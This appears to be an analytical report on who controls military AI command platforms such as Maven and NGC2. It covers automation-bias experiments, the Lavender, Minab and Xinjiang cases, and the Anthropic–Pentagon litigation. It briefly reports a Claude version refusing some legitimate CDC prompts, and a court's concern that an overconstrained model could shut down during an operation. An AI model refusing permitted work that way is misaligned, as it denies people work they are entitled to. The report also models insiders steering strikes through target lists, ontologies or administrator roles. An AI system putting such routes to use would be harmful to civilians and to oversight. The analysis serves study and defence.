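Under the 2021 rules, programme offices should identify what passes between the parts of a weapon, such as targeting data or command instructions, and specify which parts communicate by default, including with parts of other weapons. A document containing these details could usefully record which systems may share data but not commands, although the law does not currently require this. It is also unclear how firmly the rules bind a command platform such as Maven, because they apply to weapon systems and the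 Pentagon may choose whether to extend them to other software.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, a draft of the defence act for fiscal 2026, proposed simplifying the modular requirements. The final act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to inventory its rights to the technical data and software needed to maintain major systems, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Congress dropped stronger "right to repair" language. The data and software rights should help the military keep equipment working without the original supplier, but they do not settle who may decide what a platform classifies as a threat.

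A separate provision of the act, Section 1504, deals with definitions by setting up a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The group is meant to make data work together, improve information sharing and support better decisions. An older group for defence and intelligence agencies, the DoD-IC Ontology Working Group (2024), had no such backing in law and described its role as giving recommendations without seeking to dictate compliance. The act also limits money for CJADC2 until the Pentagon supplies the framework for investment and progress that GAO had found missing.

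### Definitions behind an open interface

An open interface can leave the important decisions with a supplier. Suppose one company's platform sends another's a "yes" or "no" for whether each missile battery is ready, using a field that has a published name and passes every compatibility test. If an engineer at the first company raises the minimum for readiness from four missiles to six, batteries with four or five change to "no". The interface is as open as before, and the second company's software still reads it correctly.

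Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that modular open systems law leaves this gap because it governs how systems exchange data but not the ontology. He says two platforms can therefore comply fully while both run on definitions that belong to their vendors. He slightly overstates the case, because the law does ask for documentation of what interface fields mean. But a supplier could satisfy that requirement by writing that the field shows whether a battery is available for fire missions, without disclosing the threshold of four or six, which is part of the software behind the interface.

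Kamien heads a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in how the Pentagon awards contracts. He asserts that vendors own the definitions but names no contract that grants them that ownership, and Maven's users can build some functions of their own. His warning about AI is still plausible. A coding assistant tidying a program might merge two categories or thresholds that look redundant, without anyone noticing that they had different military meanings.

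The Pentagon has invited companies to write definitions. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* reports that the AI office asked industry to develop a global logistics ontology for Maven. The office made the request through Open DAGIR, which began in May 2024 (CDAO, 2025) and aims to build government-owned repositories for data and applications. The government can own an ontology that a contractor's engineers wrote, but its officers still have to understand the thresholds well enough to object to them.

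Kamien would keep data, definitions and applications in separate layers, so that the definitions stay in place when the military changes its software. A joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve each definition, and every change would be logged and reversible. He would also give facts an expiry date. A building listed as a "military facility" would need fresh confirmation before anyone could use the entry in an operation. That check might well have caught the mistake at Minab.

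He regards the framework in the 2026 act as a start, but in March 2026 he wrote that it did not yet cover the command platforms that need it most. If it eventually does, suppliers will lose some of their power. The risk is that one body will then define "threat" for every platform. Rival layers that share an ontology are less independent than they look, and a president who could appoint the whole board could influence all of them through that ontology without taking control of any one layer.

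### Speed, jamming and upkeep

The delay comes from the people who sign, since a computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second. If the faster battery needs ten minutes to hit the launcher and a second commander takes another ten to review the strike, the total is twenty minutes, and the launcher may drive away in that time.

The added review work is easier to manage for planned strikes. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in Iran. If two people each spent ten minutes on every target, the reviews would take about 113 hours a day and require around fifteen people working eight-hour shifts. Adding them would nearly double the Scarlet Dragon targeting cell, but it would still be far smaller than its 2003 counterpart.

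Jamming is harder to plan for. A weapon that needs two signatures is useless if its crew can reach only one of the signers. Suppose the crew can reach any given commander 90 per cent of the time, and a plotter can win over any given commander with probability 0.2, independently in each case:

| Rule | Crew can get a valid order | Plotter can get a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One named commander signs | 90% | 20% |
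| Two named commanders both sign | 81% | 4% |
| Any two of three sign | 97% | 10% |

Adding a third possible signer makes the weapon more available than with one commander, and still halves the plotter's chance. Real jamming would probably cut off several commanders at once, so these figures make the last two rules look better than they are. The Navy faced a severe version of this problem, because a submarine crew might be out of contact when it needed the code. For most of the Cold War, its missile submarines therefore carried no permissive action links and instead required several officers on board to act together.

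The U.S. Army says that the 4th Infantry Division tested every part of NGC2 under cyber and electromagnetic attack in May 2026, but its announcement gives no figures for how well the system held up. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* leaves degraded communications to future research.

A mesh also needs people to maintain the agreements it relies on, and the Pentagon has struggled to do this with a simpler system. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, examined Advana, a data platform that the AI office runs. The office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without first making a data-sharing agreement. Of 29 users with special privileges, 26 had received them without accurate and complete request forms, and the office had no effective process for monitoring who used the platform. Advana is not a targeting system, but a federated mesh depends on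 the same kind of paperwork to keep one function's staff out of another's data.

Signatures require every battery to keep its list of accepted keys up to date. When a commander loses his post, every battery has to remove his key, but a battery that is out of contact won't get the message. Keys that expire after a few days would solve this, but a battery jammed for longer than that could no longer accept orders from anyone.

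## Whether a layer that only advises already directs force

Palantir and the Pentagon say that control stays with the officer who approves, because the software only advises him. Whether they are right depends on how often officers reject what the software shows them and whether they would notice what it leaves out. Requiring a second officer to approve adds little protection if both rely on the same wrong information.

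Steering a force is easier than controlling it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A commander has to sense what is happening, decide and act, so he can lose control if his picture of events is distorted, even if nobody else gains control. Somebody who distorts that picture steers the force, because it acts differently as a result, but by this definition he controls it only if he can reliably get it to do what he wants.

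### What the platform leaves out

Kamien argues that whoever controls a platform's ontology controls which situations it detects and which options leaders see first. In his example, a platform's threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" (activity that suggests an adversary is preparing for a confrontation) suits one region and one adversary. When a different adversary moves its forces, an experienced regional analyst recognises the preparation at once and rates the situation amber, but the system shows green. Because the categories belong to the vendor, she can't show the commander where the model's assumptions differ from her own judgement.

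Nobody in this example gives an order or even a recommendation. The commander keeps all his authority but doesn't act, because he sees nothing on his screen that he needs to decide. Requiring a human to approve every strike wouldn't help, because no strike is proposed.

Kamien doubts the commander would find the fault himself. When a platform produces a surprising result, people look for a wrong setting or a bad data feed and rarely question the model underneath. In his experience, most senior leaders assume the categories come from published doctrine, and few have seen the ontology.

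Kamien has a commercial interest, since his company, Mind-Alliance Systems, may gain if the Pentagon takes this work away from the platform vendors. His example is also hypothetical, and he names no real crisis in which a vendor's threshold misled a commander. The analyst in his example did see the danger, and she can tell the commander the system is wrong even if she can't explain why. The ontology determines his judgment only if he trusts the screen over her, or if nobody like her works there any more.

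A vendor who hides an event can stop a commander from reacting to it, but would find it much harder to make him take a particular action. Preventing a reaction still matters in a coup, because a plotter may need the loyal forces' displays to look normal for only a few hours.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways extend the concern from warnings to recommendations, arguing that systems that make recommendations structure a decision before a human becomes involved. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that generates target recommendations. They attribute this omission to a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement.

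The choice of AI model can also change the options an operator sees. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three language models in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An administrator who replaced one model with the other would change the advice without changing the rules on who approves it. All three models are now old, and they acted without a human reviewer, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

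### Experiments on following AI advice

Psychologists use "automation bias" for trusting a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine that should be trusted. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people after an automated aid made an error and crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it.

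Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change theirs. The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

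These rates understate how often people gave way when the AI disagreed with them. Random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, which gives them no reason to change it. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed, people gave way in between a third and a half of disagreements. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found even more deference. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in briefly shown images, and they reversed their decision most of the time when a robot randomly disagreed.

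Future officers were less likely than civilians to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made such a switch in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians when only trials in which the AI was wrong are counted and the figures are adjusted for differences such as AI knowledge and task skill.

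Kahn and colleagues credit military education and training in AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is far more common than bias. This is doubtful because only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. The study warns that it cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

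More importantly for control, the researchers also found that cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it gives influence to whoever writes the description. On a command platform, that could be the supplier or administrator who sets the confidence score beside each target.

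In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment that found no sign of deference to AI labels. They showed 81 trainee officers twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system, either right or wrong, but the labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of clips, the trainees made many more mistakes when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate effect. The trainees also knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could see the person themselves.

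The largest military study used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its summary, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

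Together, the military studies are fairly strong evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. Civilians who had only glimpsed the images deferred most, and trainee officers who could watch the scene directly deferred least. Most Maven users can't watch the scene directly, since they see a target through the platform that recommends it.

All these experiments also used advice that people could recognise as advice. A layer can change things that aren't labelled as advice, such as the position of a marker or the list of ready units, and an officer who distrusts AI may have no particular reason to distrust a map. The West Point study could not test errors of omission, the kind Kamien's green screen would cause, in which someone fails to act because the system raises no alarm.

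Even a low rate of deference gives some power to a person who can try many times. Suppose someone who controls a layer sends a false fire mission to 50 battery commanders, and each accepts it with the cadets' probability of 8.3 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.917⁵⁰, or about 99 per cent. On average, about four would fire, which could be enough to cause a massacre or start a war. The method would be poorly suited to a coup, because the other 46 or so officers would have reason to suspect that something was wrong.

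### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2024 on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. It analysed people's behaviour and social networks and rated how suspicious each person was. In the early weeks of the war, it marked about 37,000 Palestinians, according to CIGI's *AI at War*, which summarises the investigation. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, although the system was reportedly wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

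At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The review could not have caught many of them. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes the investigation's finding that officers mostly checked that the target was male, a check that would expose a mistake only if the system had marked a woman.

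The Israeli military rejected this account. It told *The Guardian* that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and her co-authors also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by *The Washington Post* and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

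These accounts differ on how long the reviews took, but in both critical accounts, superiors made the important choice. According to +972, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check the raw intelligence. According to Kahn and colleagues, commanders decided how much uncertainty to accept. If either is right, an officer who approved a name quickly may have been obeying his superiors rather than trusting a machine. This could also explain why the Israeli experiment found aversion, since its participants presumably had no commander telling them to accept the output and no backlog of targets to clear.

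Lavender is good evidence that a few people who set a threshold can steer many strikes, even though somebody else approves each one. The reported strikes all served a campaign that Israel's leaders had ordered, so they are not evidence that the engineers or administrators behind the software could have directed force against a target that the commanders did not want to hit.

A layer can also direct force through the number of targets it produces. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He and Yuval Shany argue that AI removes this restraint even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and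 leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would have destroyed less without the software.

### Minab and the Iran war

Review times for the 2026 war with Iran are harder to establish. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that humans always make the final decision, and then that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS cites, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that combined fiftyfold gain applied equally to every step, a review that once took an hour would now take 72 seconds. But much of the gain may come from gathering data faster, which could leave analysts more time to think.

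In September 2026, after the Pentagon's preliminary findings on the strike on the school in Minab, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, reports that the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Its headline overstates these findings by blaming only AI. Estimates of the dead range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children.

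Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does little to settle who or what directed the strike, because a person with the authority to stop a strike has no reason to do so when the recommendation comes from an old record and there is no newer picture to compare it with.

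According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), the United States had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike by September, but Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence. An AI check, like the human checks before it, needs a newer source than the target list.

Minab was an accident, and nobody is known to have wanted the school hit. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the commander lost some control and nobody gained it. But the checks that missed an outdated entry might also have missed a deliberately false one. So an insider who could edit the target list might be able to direct a strike, particularly on a day with more than 1,000 targets. This would probably work only where the military was already bombing, and only until somebody looked at the results.

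*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined whether people caught errors in Maven's first years. It found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. The timing alone cannot establish that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

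### The policing platform in Xinjiang

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a layer called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform sent tasks directly to officers who could use force on the country's own residents. The authorities introduced it in about 2016, during a campaign of mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used with the platform, commissioned a German security company to reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

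The platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras and wi-fi sensors with records of vehicles, phones and electricity use, and with what officers entered after visiting people's homes. Many of its rules were simple. If someone drove a car registered to another person, the platform flagged the driver for investigation. It could also flag people who used an unusual amount of electricity or whose phones had gone out of contact. During investigations, officers checked people's phones for any of 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

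An officer who received an electricity flag visited the household and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, or marked the case for further investigation. His supervisors used the same app to assign his tasks and score how well he completed them. The platform could therefore read, shape and task. At checkpoints it also came close to authorising force, because the threat level that the authorities assigned to a person affected where they could go.

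The China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, include a police bulletin on what happened to people the platform flagged. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. About two thirds of those flagged were thus detained. The rest included people under surveillance, and perhaps others whom officers had cleared or could not find.

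In December 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed another leaked list, of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. It concluded that most had done nothing unlawful. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the China Cables as fabrication, and China maintains that the camps were vocational schools that closed in 2019. The leaked records end in 2018, so they do not show how the platform works today.

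Xinjiang is the strongest evidence among these cases that advisory software can steer force. Crude rules about cars and electricity helped determine whom thousands of officers visited, and a large share of those people ended up in camps, although a human handled each case. But the software was not the only cause, because Party leaders had ordered mass detentions and an officer who cleared too many people could expect to be punished. Wang Yongzhi, a county official, released more than 7,000 detainees, according to party documents that *The New York Times* published in 2019. The Party removed him from his post and prosecuted him.

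The platform's supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, had no such hold over the police. If one of its engineers had secretly added a rule flagging senior party officials, officers might have received the tasks, but it is hard to believe they would have sent those officials to the camps.

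## Who can change, inspect or switch off the layer

As in Xinjiang, some of the engineers, administrators and officials involved with Maven and NGC2 can change the software, some can inspect how others use it, and some can switch it off, but few could do all three without help.

### Who holds which power

The Pentagon does not publish Maven's access rules, so the table below relies partly on how such software normally works.

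| Who has access | Powers | Can deny service to |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Read, and sometimes shape or task, within their role; commanders authorise | Nobody beyond their own part of the work |
| Application developers | Shape, through their own application | Anyone who depends on that application |
| Administrators | Read, shape and task, if they can assign roles | Chosen users or units |
| The layer's supplier | Shape, through updates; also read and task if its staff run the system | Everyone, though slowly unless it runs the servers |
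| The cloud host | Read, unless encryption prevents it | Everyone, at once |
| The programme office | Shape, through the updates and definitions it approves | Everyone, by withdrawing approval |
| Political leaders | Authorise, and order others to use the remaining powers | Everyone, by an order to the office or the suppliers |

Most of Maven's more than 100,000 users probably do little more than read, but some also add information. The Marine Corps now requires a new app inside Maven for situation reports, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*. One false report would mislead other users about one place for a short time.

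A developer can mislead far more people. NGC2 brings together more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Engineers at a vendor whose model finds vehicles in imagery could remove every launcher of a certain type from the map. They could order a strike only if their application also had permission to send fire missions.

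An administrator probably comes closest to commanding a force without the authority to do so. If he can assign roles, he can give his own account a brigade commander's role and approve a strike. The battery would receive an approval that looked genuine, and only a check outside the layer, such as a signature from the real commander's device, would show that it was false.

Palantir's control over Maven depends on who owns and runs it, and public descriptions conflict. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. The Marine Corps calls it government-owned and contractor-operated. All three could be right if the government owns the servers and the data while Palantir owns the code. Palantir could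 then not take the data if it left, but the Pentagon might not be free to have another company maintain the code.

The cloud host could cut off every user at once by shutting down its machines. Altering what users see would be harder, because the host would have to understand Palantir's software well enough to change it unnoticed. The programme office can also stop the software by withdrawing the security approval that military software needs to run. The President and the Secretary of Defense can lawfully order the use of force and tell the programme office to drop a supplier, and they don't need accounts on the system to do either.

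### The Army's memo on NGC2

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, warned in an internal memo that the Army had little control over it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* reports that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the platform kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed, and reviewers had found serious flaws in at least one of them. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access.

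A disloyal officer using that version could have seen everything without an administrator's help, and investigators could not have found out what he had looked at.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not answer Chiulli's memo, which covered the whole system and the outside applications on it. Chiulli's supervisor, the Army's chief information officer Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security weaknesses.

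Soldiers were already firing live shells with the system while it was still a prototype, a stage at which weak security is common. Anduril had it working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. At the end of September, the company described an exercise at Fort Carson in which crews fired 26 live howitzer missions through the new system while other crews beside them used the old one.

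By the 2026 Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin in California, the Army was vetting the software much more thoroughly. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of the Army's command systems, told reporters that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defences during the past year. Axios reports that in recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

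These steps deal with the unverified software and part of the complaint about monitoring. Officials said less about whether each user can now see only what they need. Automatic quarantine also creates a new way to deny service, because whoever writes the rule for "unusual behaviour" could cut off the application a brigade uses to send fire missions, and the cutoff would look like a security precaution.

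### One office for Maven

Project Maven at first belonged to the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but in 2022 the Biden administration split it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took the geospatial work and produced the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions, according to CSIS.

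In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to transfer Maven's administration, oversight and support from NGA to a programme office inside the AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Responsibility for approving the security of Maven and its cloud infrastructure also moves from NGA to the research and engineering directorate under Emil Michael. Feinberg wanted Maven to become a programme of record, with formal approval and stable funding, by the end of September. He expected the change to create "clear lines of accountability".

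Payment, administration and security approval for Maven now all come under Michael, who also negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the assessment that called the company a national security threat. Previously, NGA both administered Maven and approved its security, but an office outside NGA paid for the licences. One office is easier to hold responsible than three that can blame one another. Michael does not command any troops, but a president who wanted to alter Maven could now work through one loyal official, where he would previously have needed an intelligence agency's cooperation as well.

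The speed of the transfer worried some observers. Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt aggressive for a programme that had grown so quickly, and a former senior defence official doubted that the Pentagon could know the system was secure.

The Pentagon has since made an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, Maven's programme director. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, an official asked about her appointment said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Pentagon leaders had also suggested a larger office that would combine Maven with a data mesh for units in the field. It is not publicly clear whether Maven formally became a programme of record by the September deadline.

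### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's demand

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a supplier trying to limit how a military uses its AI. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, and that it reached them through Palantir.

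Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

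Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on a classified network. It could train a replacement, but the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test that model before approving it for use. Training does give a supplier some power over how a model behaves. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

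In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be included in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

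Michael later said that Anthropic had also expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A company that approved individual uses this way would come close to authorising them. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He signed the formal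 designation on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

### The litigation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.

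The government changed its argument during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version. Judge Lin answered that many defence IT vendors could try the same thing through an update.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law and upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version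 and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber" for ever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

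On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the matter was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing and said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

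If the ruling stands, a Secretary can exclude a supplier for openly keeping a limit on how the military uses its product. A supplier's refusal would then be a weaker safeguard against a head of government, because the next company would know it could be excluded for refusing. The majority's definition would seem to cover Palantir at least as easily as Anthropic, since a company that maintains a command platform can also change how the platform works, whatever the company's motives.

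### How far the Pentagon has replaced Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. A memo in early March set a deadline of 2 September, and another, dated 2 April, extended it again, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If so, the department probably replaced Claude there in less than five months, during a war. Michael added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than both.

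Michael's later figure is better evidence of how much work has moved than the doubts Toh and Mullins raised in October, which rest partly on reports from March. He did, however, have a strong incentive to describe the change as a success. It is less certain how well the new models do that work. As the Pentagon began the phase-out, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer than changing the model.

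The Pentagon now has several models to choose from. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

### Whether Palantir or Anduril could be replaced as readily

Anthropic had leverage because it was the only model supplier on classified networks, and it lost that leverage when others arrived. Palantir is in a stronger position. It says its software can work with many language models. As models become easier to exchange, each model supplier has less power over the Pentagon, but the Pentagon still needs the software that connects the models. Palantir kept its place throughout the dispute even though its own product had been using Claude.

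A rival to Palantir would have to reconnect well over 179 data sources, rebuild the ontology, and persuade officers to trust the result. AI agents that write code could speed up the reconnection. Retraining would be harder to shorten, because one day of training for each of 100,000 users adds up to about 400 years of work. The Pentagon has replaced Maven's main supplier before, when Google left, but the project was much smaller then.

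Anduril may be easier to replace for now. Lockheed Martin led its own version of NGC2 until June 2026, so the Army has engineers and soldiers who know an alternative. Anduril will become harder to replace as every division adopts its data layer. Because Anduril also makes drones, a dispute with the company could affect some of the weapons as well as the software that directs them.

A government also has leverage over its suppliers. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests how an administration might treat a company that it couldn't replace. Palantir's engineers are subject to American law, and much of its business comes from the government. If Palantir refused to support an unlawful operation, a president might order the company to continue, or find staff willing to keep the existing version running.

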